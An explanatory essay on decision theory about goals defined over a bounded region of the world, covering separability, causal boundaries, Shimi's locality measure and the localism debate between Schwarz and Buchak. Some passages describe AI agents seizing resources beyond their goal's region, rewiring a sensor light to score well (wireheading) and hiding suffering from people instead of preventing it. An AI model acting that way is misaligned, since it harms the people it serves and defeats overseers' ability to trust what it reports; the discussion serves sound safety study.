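# Defining goals and values over a bounded region instead of an entire world history

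## What it means for a goal to concern a region

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions, given what it believes and wants. The standard theory represents what the agent wants as a ranking of outcomes. The fullest possible outcome is a world history, which is a complete description of everything that happens at every place and time. No person or machine could write one down or check whether it had come true, so writers in decision theory, ethics and the study of artificial agents have looked at goals that concern only a region, meaning a finite part of a world history. The rest of the world then matters only through what reaches the region's edge.

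### World histories and utility functions

The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the standard framework with a person deciding whether to move onto a boat or stay in their home town. The person cannot control whether the boat is seaworthy, and decision theorists call such a condition a state of the world. An action and a state together produce an outcome: life on a boat without storm damage, life on a boat with storm damage, or life as usual.

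A utility function U gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action a is the average of these numbers, with each state s counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, −10 and 5, and the person thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the boat is seaworthy. Living on it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so staying in town, which has a utility of 5, is the better choice.

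"Life on a boat, no storm damage" leaves out nearly everything, including the person's health, the neighbours and the next century. If any of these could matter to the person, a careful modeller adds it to the description, until the outcome is a whole world history. The number of possible histories grows much faster than the description. A toy world of 1,000 on-off variables, followed over ten moments, has 2^10,000 possible histories, a number more than 3,000 digits long. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent living inside the world it describes is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The paper contrasts this agent with someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and might hold all of it in mind.

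### The definition of a local goal

Let h be a world history, R a region, and h|R the part of h that falls within R. A utility function U is local to R when there is some function u such that, for every history h,

U(h) = u(h|R)

Any two histories that agree on R get the same value, however much they differ elsewhere. In the toy world above, a goal that depends on three variables at the last moment can be specified by a table of only eight numbers.

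A goal that is local to one region is also local to every larger region that contains it, so every goal is trivially local to the whole world. The useful question is how small R can be. The answer depends on the words "every history", which have to cover histories that the laws of nature forbid. For example, a perfect thermometer's dial always shows the true temperature of a room. If only lawful histories count, the dial always matches the temperature, so the goal of a warm room is local to the dial. If the laws are also deterministic, so that the state of the world at one moment fixes its state at all others, every goal about the year 3000 is local to this morning. Once the definition also covers histories in which the dial is wrong, the goal of a warm room depends on the room and is no longer local to the dial.

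Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use a closely related definition. They divide a universe into n regions, each with its own state and its own rule for how that state changes when the agent acts there. The agent's utility is the sum of one term per region, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), evaluated at the end of the history. The agent is "indifferent" to region i when Uᵢ is constant, so its goal is local to the other regions taken together. This sum is a stronger condition than locality, because it implies that the value of what happens in one region never depends on what happens in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that separate regions are an idealisation, since real physics has no intrinsic boundaries.

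### Causal graphs and boundary conditions

A region can be a stretch of space and time. It can also be a set of variables in a causal model, and there it is easier to say exactly what its edge consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains such models with a gas grill and three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
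- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, gas level and flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the other variables are 0 or 1. Drawing an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left gives a causal graph, in which each arrow marks a direct cause. Four variables have no arrows pointing into them: whether the gas is connected, the knob's setting, whether the igniter is pressed, and whether the meat is on. These four determine the values of all the others. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done.

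If the region is the flame and the meat's final state, working out what happens there requires knowing the gas level, the state of the igniter and whether the meat is on. The knob's position isn't needed, because the knob affects the flame only through the gas level. These three values are the region's boundary conditions, meaning the facts about its edge needed to determine what happens inside, or the probabilities of what happens. Other conditions, such as enough oxygen for a flame, are assumed in the model. For a region of space over a period of time, the boundary conditions are the state inside at the start and whatever crosses the edge during the period.

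When chance plays a part, the boundary conditions fix probabilities, and the idea that matters is conditional independence. A and B are independent given C when

Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)

C "screens off" A from B if someone who already knows C learns nothing more about A from learning B. In a well-behaved causal graph, a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its own effects. This property, called the Markov condition, lets a modeller replace the world outside a region with a few values at the region's edge.

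Screening off can fail when the model omits a common cause. Suppose a cold night both lowers the gas pressure and slows the cooking, and the model leaves out the weather. A cook who sees the knob on high and the gas level low can guess that the night is cold and the meat will be underdone. The cook couldn't have guessed this from the gas level alone, so the gas level no longer screens off the knob from the meat. Coarse measurement causes a similar problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a common cause recorded only as "high" or "low" will generally fail to screen off its effects from each other.

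A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For a single variable in a causal graph, the smallest blanket usually consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the flame is the gas level, the igniter, the cooked meat and whether the meat was on. Whether the meat was on matters because it affects what can be inferred from the meat being raw. If a gust can blow out the flame, raw meat is evidence of a gust, unless nobody put the meat on. A blanket thus includes effects of the flame, which help in inferring what it did, while boundary conditions include only what is needed to predict what it will do. Some information also crosses the edges of real systems, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has proposed measures of how much.

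### What a goal depends on and what achieving it takes

A goal can concern a single room even when achieving it depends on things across a country. An agent that wants the room at 23 °C may need to know tomorrow's weather and to influence a boiler, a fuel supplier and the people who open the window. None of these belongs to R, so the goal is met if the room is at 23 °C, regardless of what happens to them.

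Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent may strip a region for fuel even when its goal does not depend on that region at all. In their "Bit Universe", each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently leaves an X, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose one region has a weight of zero. If the other regions start with a total of at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in that region, or all but one.

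Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a general version. If resources from a region the goal ignores would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, and gathering them yields at least as much as it uses, then every optimal strategy gathers resources there. The theorem concerns perfect optimisers, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it may have little bearing on what particular bounded algorithms do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found at least some truth in the broader claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He doubted how much the claim can predict, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its final goals. Still, the Bit Universe shows that an agent whose goal concerns only one region may act outside it.

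Nor does behaviour reveal which region a goal is local to. Suppose an agent has a utility function u over distant facts X, which it never observes directly. Define a new function over its observations o and actions a alone:

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, a]

The rewritten function u′ gives the value of u that the agent expects, given what it has seen and done. An agent that maximises u′ makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises u. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the formal description of agents, gives a more everyday example. Alice values the outside world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. An observer could instead suppose that she values only her own observations and intensely dislikes the observation of going in. Both descriptions fit, though the second needs a special clause for that observation. u′ also has the agent's beliefs built into it, so it would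 have to change if the agent adopted a different model of the world. Someone who writes down a goal can stipulate its region, but an observer has to infer the region from the simplest description of the agent's behaviour or look inside the agent.

### Shimi's measure of locality

Adam Shimi (2020), in *Locality of Goals*, tried to express the reach of a goal as a single quantity. Given a model of the world that contains the system, he looks for the smallest ball, centred on the system, that suffices to evaluate the goal. Locality is inversely proportional to the radius of that ball:

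locality ∝ 1 / (smallest radius that suffices)

He gives three examples. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Maintain the temperature of the room at 23 °C" is less local, though the ball is still small. "No death from cancer in the whole world" needs a ball that contains every living person.

Shimi's interest in the measure came from AI safety. A system whose goal concerns its own input may tamper with its sensor instead of changing the world, which researchers call wireheading. A system whose goal concerns the environment may gather resources it was never meant to have, or destroy things its goal doesn't cover.

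The idea came partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed in *The Intentional Stance* that the same simple thermostat could, with different attachments, control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the device ties it to heat, so Shimi interprets its goal as being about its sensor. The idea also came from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who drew a boundary around the system and sorted goals by what they depend on.

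| The goal depends on | Shimi's example | Where one must look |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A basic thermostat keeping its sensor reading above a threshold | The sensor |
| Output | A robot that only twitches | The robot's movements |
| Internal state | A very depressed person who wants only to feel good | The person's own state |
| Environment | Most human goals | The world outside, near or far |

Many goals combine these four. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* formalizes them, with utility functions that can take any combination as arguments. The essay also warns that the boundary between an agent and its environment is part of the model and does not exist in nature.

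If the model includes time, the ball extends into the past and the future. Shimi compares a robot that simply twitches with one that maximises its twitching over the next second, the next two seconds, or the entire future. He distinguishes this from the ordinary contrast between short-term and long-term goals. Suppose someone's goal is that, at every moment, they have an ice cream within the four hours before or after. This goal never ends, but one can check each part of it within an eight-hour window. Under the definition U(h) = u(h|R), however, the region R for the whole goal must include the entire future.

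### Why a region serves better than a radius

One of several objections a reader raised in the comments under Shimi's essay was that the measure leaves unclear whose looking counts. Suppose an observer can tell that a system has succeeded by reading a memory cell 30 centimetres away, while the system has to consult another cell 200 miles away. Either distance could be the radius. The reader thought the longer one more relevant to safety, because it indicates something about how far the system will reach. But both are distances to evidence, and the definition of a local goal doesn't mention evidence. The same reader suggested that there are no environmental goals, since a system can only ever check its inputs, outputs and internal states. This also confuses what a goal depends on with how anyone finds out whether it has been met. Shimi's wording encourages the confusion by describing locality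 as how far one must look to "check" a goal.

The next objection, which is harder to answer, is that the worst-case distance needed to evaluate a goal may have no upper limit. For "keep this room above 23 degrees", the distance depends on where the room is, and someone might move it across the continent, or cut it in four and send each piece to a different galaxy. The reader therefore expected almost every environmental goal to score zero and almost every other goal to score about one, so a number would add little to the plain distinction between the two kinds of goal.

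A single number also does not distinguish distance from size. A goal about an entire galaxy gets the same score as a goal about one vase on the galaxy's far side. The reader proposed adding up the radii of several small balls that together contain the relevant information, and remarked that the region itself usually matters most and need not be in one piece. Shimi was receptive to a related point from another commenter. His notion of locality came from distributed computing, where it measures how far across a network a node must gather information to compute its output. He noted that newer work in that field also measures how much of the network the node must examine, and that this part can differ greatly from a ball.

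Specifying the region solves the problem of the vase, because the vase and the galaxy are different regions, one inside the other. Regions that do not overlap have no such order, and nothing forces them onto a common scale. Specifying the region only partly solves the problem of the moving room. If R is a fixed block of space, a goal about the room stops being local to R as soon as the room can leave. If R is a set of variables, it can include "the temperature of this room" wherever the room is, but then the modeller has to define what counts as the same room and decide whether four pieces of it in four galaxies have a temperature at all. This replaces the problem of unbounded distance with the question of how to choose variables, which has an answer at least in ordinary cases.

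### Where the views divide

One view is that value belongs to complete histories, so a local utility function is at best a convenient stand-in for a larger one. A second is that a region has value in its own right. A third is that a rational agent does not need to evaluate complete histories. A fourth is that an agent's goals still concern the whole world, but it may ignore distant consequences when it decides.

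Much of the disagreement depends on facts about boundaries. It is unclear whether the world contains boundaries that a goal could use, or only ones that a modeller draws. Even given a boundary, if an agent had acted differently, things outside the region might also have been different, such as the past that led to the action or the choices of other agents who reason the same way. Much of what is at stake may lie outside the region, and many small decisions, each harmless within its own region, may add up to something nobody would have chosen. A human overseer who approves or rejects an agent's behaviour faces the same limits as the agent, so it also matters whether checking a region is enough to make the behaviour acceptable. An agent with a goal about "this region" must also be able to tell which region it is in.

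## The case for valuing entire histories

People often care about how a result came about as well as about the result. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, takes an example from Mark Machina. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie or to her son Ben. She can also toss a fair coin, and she prefers to do that because it is fairest. If her utility depends only on which child gets the treat, the toss has an expected utility of

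0.5 × U(Abbie gets it) + 0.5 × U(Ben gets it)

An average of two numbers cannot be higher than both of them, so no choice of utilities makes the toss the mother's best option. Her preference fits the standard theory only if "Abbie gets the treat by winning a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets the treat because her mother picked her", even though Abbie ends up with the treat in both.

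Whether someone kept a promise depends on what they said, perhaps decades earlier and in another country. Two lives can contain the same good and bad years in opposite orders, and a person may prefer the life that gets better. Yet no single year shows which of the two lives it belongs to. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a choice between killing one prisoner and letting a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. The prisoner dies either way. Pettigrew, following Bernard Williams, holds that it is neither irrational nor immoral to think the prisoner's death is worse if one does the killing oneself.

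Each of these goals can still be defined over a bounded region if the region is large enough. The mother's kitchen contains the coin as well as the children, and a lifetime contains all of its years. So the examples are evidence against defining goals over final states or small regions, but the case for complete histories needs a further argument, which is that nobody can fix in advance how much context a goal will need. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, describes an idea popular in ethics, that the outcome of an act is everything that would be the case if the agent chose it. Such an outcome cannot omit anything the agent cares about, however strange the agent's goals are.

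Valuing entire histories does not require an agent to care about everything. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats an outcome as a set of maximally specific possible worlds, so "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the set of all worlds where the tower is in Rome. An agent can give every world in such a set the same value if it doesn't care about the differences among them.

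### Schwarz's attack on localism

In *Localism in decision theory* (2017), Schwarz uses "localism" for a doctrine he finds dominant in economics, psychology and social science. Localists describe an outcome by a restricted list of features. The most extreme version lists only the money the agent receives, and milder versions add social status or well-being. All versions leave out the act that produced the outcome, the state of the world in which the agent chose it, and the available alternatives.

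"Local" here means that a feature's value does not depend on its context. Limiting value to a region of space and time is a special case, in which the excluded context is everything outside the region. A region can be large enough to include the context a goal needs, as the kitchen includes the coin, so an objection to localism applies to a regional goal only when the region is too small.

Schwarz argues that the best-known counterexamples to expected utility theory are really counterexamples to localism. In one, from the economist Maurice Allais, someone chooses a lottery and then draws a ball from an urn of 100. Their prize depends on the lottery and the ball's colour. They choose first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D.

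| Lottery | Red (80 balls) | Green (19 balls) | Blue (1 ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B over A, since they will probably get nothing either way, and C over D, since C is certain. If only the money counts, preferring B to A requires

0.19 × U(£1,200) + 0.01 × U(£0) > 0.20 × U(£1,000)

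and preferring C to D requires exactly the reverse. No utilities satisfy both. But a person who chooses D and draws the blue ball has lost a certain £1,000, while a person who chooses B and draws it never had a safe option. Schwarz would describe the first outcome as "£0 and incurred avoidable risk", and the contradiction then disappears. Regret could explain some of these choices, though not all. In a variation in Schwarz's textbook, the draw takes place after the chooser's death and the money goes to children who need never learn how they came by it. The chooser may still prefer B and C.

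The same treatment works for possessions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less arbitrarily, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap. A utility function over only mugs and money cannot account for these choices, but one that also covers giving up something she already owns can.

Schwarz thinks it is unhelpful to call desires for fairness, integrity or even risk irrational merely because they concern context. A poker player who takes wild chances for the thrill may be doing what they want. If the player also wants to be someone who makes money in the long run, the two desires conflict, and Schwarz thinks this conflict is what's irrational. A localist cannot describe the conflict, because neither desire is about the payoff of a single hand.

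### Buchak's defence

The philosopher Lara Buchak also thinks that people who choose B and C can be rational, but she explains their choices differently. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she compares two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $0 or $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Buchak calls Alice's reason local because it is about the outcomes, and Bob's global because it is about the gamble as a whole.

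Her own theory leaves Bob's utilities alone and changes the rule that combines them. For a gamble with two outcomes, the better one having probability p, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r(p) is the weight the agent gives to a benefit that comes only with probability p. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a probability of one half gets a weight of 0.25, so the coin toss is worth 25 to Bob and the sure $50 is worth 50.

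Schwarz calls chapter 4 of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) "basically a defence of localism". That label needs some care, because in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) Buchak lets an outcome include everything the individual cares about. Her example of a job at a start-up counts a sense of accomplishment and a pleasant workday as well as the pay. But she opposes rescuing expected utility theory by including the act, or its riskiness, in the outcome.

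Her main objection is that this makes the theory too easy to satisfy. Suppose that "£50 as a result of f" and "£50 as a result of g" are different outcomes. Then no outcome of f is an outcome of any other act. If an agent prefers f to g, an observer can give every outcome of f a utility of 2 and every outcome of g a utility of 1, so the expected utilities are 2 and 1 whatever the probabilities are. If the agent prefers g, the observer swaps the numbers. Any ranking of acts is therefore consistent with maximising expected utility, whatever the agent believes. This objection applies fully to complete histories, because each history includes the act the agent performed.

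Buchak argues that if any behaviour can count as rational, the theory gives nobody a reason to choose differently. Buchak also argues that if very different beliefs and desires fit the same choices, an observer cannot work out from those choices what the agent believes or wants. Pettigrew adds that the observer could then learn nothing about the utilities of a third act's outcomes from how someone ranks two other acts. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* raises a related underdetermination problem for AI systems that try to learn a person's values from behaviour.

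Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends. She assigns utility to the ends, and a pair made of an act and its result mixes means with ends. Williams's prisoner example challenges that separation, since a person who minds being the killer cares about the act itself.

### Schwarz's reply and what it costs

Schwarz replies to the charge about rationality that the theory does rule out some behaviour once we know something about the agent's beliefs, desires or preferences. Participants in a world chess championship want to win and can see the board, so a move that needlessly loses the game is a mistake, with or without localism. Schwarz accepts that the theory rules out nothing when we have no such information. If someone's basic desire is to choose one way in one problem and another way in the next, they do well by their own standards when they choose that way.

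On interpretation, he grants that many sets of beliefs and desires will fit the same choices, but replies that nobody seriously expects to define beliefs and desires by choices alone, since beliefs also depend on what a person perceives. If interpretation does need limits on desire, localism's limits are peculiar, because they permit a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217 but exclude a desire for fairness.

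The reply about rationality seems right. The other reply is less complete, because Schwarz suggests ruling out bizarre desires and keeping sensible ones without giving a rule for telling them apart. Pettigrew does propose a rule for attitudes to risk, which is to multiply the utility of getting a prize for certain by a factor that depends on the act's riskiness. Buchak concedes that this constrains the utilities enough to avoid her main objection, but she finds a different fault in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. She applies the rule to a gamble whose four prizes have ordinary utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6, for an agent with r(p) = p². The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, which puts the best prize last. Subtracting 3 from each of the original utilities changes none of the agent's preferences among acts, but the new utilities become 0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the worst prize last.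 The new utilities can't represent how the agent ranks the outcomes, because their order depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, complain that philosophers often redescribe outcomes only where it helps. If the outcome for a gambler who wins nothing includes regret, so should the outcome for a cautious person who misses the larger prize, and the prediction then depends on which regret is stronger. Schwarz thinks the wider dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of demand from a utility function over material goods, while he wants a general account of how beliefs and goals bear on choice. He accepts that a simple local model may predict well under certain conditions, but denies that it sets a standard for what people should want.

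His textbook admits one "genuine cost" of valuing entire histories. John von Neumann's method measures the utility of outcomes by asking an agent to compare them with lotteries over other outcomes. But no lottery can award the prize "Abbie gets the treat without any chance process", because a lottery is a chance process. Every complete history raises this problem, since it already specifies whether a lottery took place. Leonard Savage, who distinguished the "small world" of a decision model from the "grand world" it simplifies, also needed outcomes that are logically independent of the states. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by having the agent rank propositions. If two histories are each possible, then "one or the other of these happens" is also possible, and an agent can compare it with other propositions.

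Rationality therefore doesn't require localism, but Schwarz's reply doesn't imply that an agent must care about distant things. By his standards, an agent that wants only a warm room is as rational as the mother with her coin.

### Local utilities as summaries

Jeffrey's theory also suggests where the value of a nearby fact may come from. If A and B cannot both be true, his rule is

U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B)

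A fact that doesn't specify an entire history is true in many histories. Its utility is the average of those histories' utilities, weighted by how likely each history is if the fact holds. Desires therefore depend partly on beliefs. For example, someone might want a hammer because they believe it will help them hang a picture.

The same reasoning explains why the function u′ of the previous section, which takes only observations and actions, leads to the same choices as a utility function u over distant facts X. An agent considering an action a can work out the expected value of u directly. It can also proceed in two steps, first finding the expected value of u for each observation o it might go on to make, and then averaging over those observations:

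E[u(X) | a] = Σ P(o | a) × E[u(X) | o, a] = Σ P(o | a) × u′(o, a)

The sum runs over all possible observations, and "given a" means given that the agent itself brings about a. Both calculations give each action the same score, so they favour the same action. The distant facts are no longer inputs to u′, but they determined every one of its values, so a utility function that looks local may be a summary of a global one.

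### The patient and the light

Suppose an agent cares only whether a distant patient recovers, and assigns utility 1 to recovery and 0 to anything else. It cannot see the patient, only a light controlled by equipment at the hospital. The patient recovers with probability 0.9 if the light is green and 0.2 if it is red. A utility function for the light alone would be u′(green) = 0.9 and u′(red) = 0.2.

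Suppose the light turns green half the time if the agent does nothing. The patient's chance of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The agent could send medicine, which raises the chance of a green light to 0.8 without changing how reliable the light is. It could also rewire the light to be green whatever happens at the hospital.

| Action | Chance of a green light | Score from the light alone | Chance of recovery |
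|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Send medicine | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Force the light green | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

An agent that scores only the light will rewire it to show green. The patient then has a 0.55 chance of recovery, when 0.76 was possible. The figure of 0.9 was correct for a light that responded to the patient, but the rewired light no longer does.

Including the action in the utility function corrects the mistake. The entries for an untouched light stay at 0.9 and 0.2, the entry for a light the agent has forced to green becomes 0.55, and sending medicine now scores highest. But 0.55 can't be worked out from the light alone. Someone has to know the patient's chance of recovering without treatment, and that rewiring the light does nothing for the patient. On a ward where only 30 per cent of untreated patients recover, the entry would have to be 0.3. Covering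 the light with a green filter or telephoning the hospital would need further entries, which also depend on facts about the hospital.

A designer could try to avoid valuing entire histories by giving a score of zero to any tampering with the light, but would still have to say which actions are tampering. Sending medicine also makes a green light more likely, and the designer needs a causal model of the hospital to know that it does so by helping the patient. The rule against tampering therefore depends on the part of the world that the designer was trying to leave out.

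All this assumes that the agent cares about the patient. If it simply likes green lights, forcing the light to turn green fully achieves what it wants, and its utility function isn't a summary of any larger goal. The example shows that a local proxy can fail when an agent cares about things farther away, but not that every agent cares about such things.

### The pointers problem

The problem raised by the patient and the light also arises when AI safety researchers try to build systems that serve human values. Much of what people care about consists of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person never observes directly. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a summary of work on this problem, warns that an AI system guided only by people's judgements of which world is better would optimise people's estimates of their values. Such a system could do as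 well by hiding suffering from people as by preventing it. Giving people a wider view would not fully solve this, because they cannot observe some of what they value, such as another person's experience of happiness or the condition of beings nobody knows exist.

The problem is named for the task of pointing to the right thing in the world. A person's values are stated in terms of that person's own model, and a system with a different model has to find what those terms correspond to. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. For example, a physician in 1700 might have wanted a patient's four humours in balance, but a complete and accurate history of the patient's body would contain no humours. The physician presumably wanted the patient to be well, but that is an interpretation of the physician, and no amount of detail about the body would provide it.

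This also complicates the case for valuing complete histories. An agent can only value histories as its own model describes them, and that model may be incomplete or wrong. Some writers, including Abram Demski, go further and reject the assumption that utility must be defined over whole worlds. If it is defined over whole worlds, the physician's utility function has to be translated before it can rank the histories that could actually happen.

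## The case for valuing a region on its own

People make decisions, many of them good, without being able to describe a complete world history. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) considered the alternative of surveying every policy for the rest of one's life, in full detail and against every unknown state of the world, and then choosing one. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people consider only a few features of the world and choose as well as they can on that basis.

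People need simplified models, but a simplified model could still be an approximation of a ranking of complete histories. The case for giving a region its own utility function is stronger if the agent ranks outcomes there in the same order whatever happens elsewhere, a property economists call separability. The agent can then pick the best option without finding out anything about the rest of the world, as long as its choice doesn't affect anything outside the region.

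### Weak separability

Write a history as h = (x, y), where x is everything inside the region and y is everything outside. The region is weakly separable if the agent's ranking of any two insides, x and x′, is the same for every y. The agent's utility function then has the form

U(h) = F(u(x), y), with F increasing in u

We can define u by fixing the outside at any y₀ and setting u(x) = U(x, y₀). Because the ranking of x doesn't depend on y, a higher u(x) means a better history for any given y.

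The local utility functions defined earlier, U(h) = u(h|R), are the special case in which utility does not depend on y. Weak separability is a much weaker condition, because it allows the agent to care a great deal about what happens outside the region. A parent may care more about a child abroad than about anything at home, and still rank what happens at home the same way whatever happens to the child.

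Separability can also hold in only one direction. Someone may prefer a warm house to a cold one in any weather, but like snow only when the house is warm. The house is then separable from the weather, but not the other way around.

A region can't always be valued on its own, because the value of what's in it may depend on something outside it. Suppose the region is a drawer, in which the agent can keep either a left glove or £3. The matching right glove is at the office, unless someone has lost it. A pair of gloves has a utility of 10, and a single glove is useless.

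| In the drawer | Right glove at the office | Right glove lost |
|---|---|---|
| Left glove | 10 | 0 |
| £3 | 3 | 3 |

The left glove is better than the money in one case and worse in the other, so no function of the drawer's contents gives the right ranking in both. Extending the region to the office would solve the problem. The agent could also keep the smaller region and give each item its expected utility, as in the example of the patient and the light. If the right glove is safe with probability p, the left glove is worth p × £10, which is more than the £3 when p is above 0.3. But the agent then needs a different utility function over the drawer's contents for each value of p, and news from the office can reverse its ranking of them.

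### When value is a sum

Additive separability is a stronger property, under which utility is a sum with one term for each part of the world, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's divided universe. The economist Gérard Debreu worked out when a ranking can be represented this way. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) gives a version in which preferences must be continuous, at least three of the parts must matter to the agent, and every combination of parts must be separable from the rest. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) presents the theorem for general topological spaces, which helps here because what happens in a region is seldom just a quantity of goods.

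The requirement of three parts matters because a boundary divides the world into only two, the inside and the outside. Two parts can each be separable from the other even when the value of the whole is not the sum of their separate values. For positive numbers x and y, the function x + y + x²y increases in both, so each is separable from the other, but no rescaling turns it into a sum of a function of x and a function of y. Getting such a sum requires either dividing the world more finely or adding a further condition.

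In 1968 another economist, W. M. Gorman, proved that separability in a few overlapping regions can be enough to force a sum. Suppose that two separable regions overlap, that neither contains the other, and that every part of them matters to the agent. Under continuity conditions much like Debreu's, the overlap and the two remainders are then separable as well, and value within the combined region is a sum over these three pieces. Take a house with a kitchen, a hall and a study. If the agent's ranking of what happens in the kitchen and hall never depends on anything else, and the same is true of the hall and study, then

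U(h) = F(k(kitchen) + l(hall) + s(study), everything else)

A left glove in the kitchen and a right glove in the study would violate this, because the value of each depends on the other. Treating two overlapping regions as self-contained commits an agent to a view about how their contents combine, so the agent can't choose its self-contained regions independently of each other.

Debreu's sum represents only a ranking of outcomes, which isn't enough to rank gambles. Suppose a single glove now has a utility of 1, no gloves have 0, and a pair still has 10. One coin toss gives the agent both gloves or neither, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Another gives the agent either the left glove or the right, for an expected utility of 1. Each glove has a 50% chance of being received in both tosses, so a sum of separate utilities would make the tosses equally good. But the agent prefers the first,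 even though each glove is weakly separable from the other.

Expected utility theory includes a separability condition, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two acts lead to the same results whenever some event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those results are. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives a definition general enough to cover both this condition and the separability of regions. But Savage's condition concerns alternative states of the world, only one of which is real, so a left glove in one state can never be worn with a right glove in another. Two regions of the same world both exist, so the value of a left glove in one can depend on whether there is a right glove in the other. An agent can therefore accept all of expected utility theory and still have no separable regions.

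Limits on computation provide a different argument for sums. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) adds a requirement to expected utility theory, which is that an agent can't make choices that would involve solving problems computer scientists think are fundamentally hard. Agents that meet this requirement behave as if they made some of their decisions separately from others. In *High Dimensional Decision Theory*, Camara finds that when outcomes have many dimensions, maximising expected utility is intractable for most utility functions. If the agent also prefers more of each dimension and doesn't care how the dimensions are labelled, only additively separable utility functions are tractable.

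This is the best reason to expect bounded agents to value parts of the world separately. But some things are still useful only in combination, like a left glove and a right one. Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can do better by its own standards if it uses rules of thumb that look irrational to an outside observer. An agent that cares about pairs of gloves may therefore prefer pursuing them imperfectly to adopting a goal it can maximise exactly.

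### Savage's grand world and small worlds

In Savage's idealised theory, a person makes only one decision, which is how to live. He admitted that this was highly unrealistic and said he discussed it "tongue in cheek", but he needed it to say what a smaller decision ought to reproduce. The grand world contains every state that bears on this one decision, and a small world describes the same states more coarsely. For example, if each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states. If only one egg is brown and someone asks only about that egg, their small world has two states, each covering 2,048 of the original ones. A region also yields a small world, in which each state covers all the histories that agree on what happens inside the region.

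In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each of these "consequences" is a gamble on the rest of Jones's life, though the obvious analysis treats it as a definite enjoyment. The convertible is more fragile, which is worth putting up with only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. If he expected illness in the family, he would buy neither car, and if he feared inflation, he would gladly exchange the money for almost anything durable. Savage therefore defined a small-world consequence as a grand-world act, whose final value depends on the state of the grand world.

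He then asked when a small world gives the right answers. Suppose that Jones holds lottery tickets with the cars and the money as prizes, and that his preferences among tickets satisfy all of Savage's postulates for rational choice. Savage proved that each prize can then keep its grand-world expected utility as its utility in the small world, a result he found somewhat surprising. The probabilities are less obliging. They agree with those of the grand world only if, for any two prizes f and g and any small-world event B that has some chance of occurring,

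E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

The average advantage of one prize over another must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. Savage called a small world that meets this condition a microcosm. He called one that satisfies the postulates but not this condition a pseudo-microcosm.

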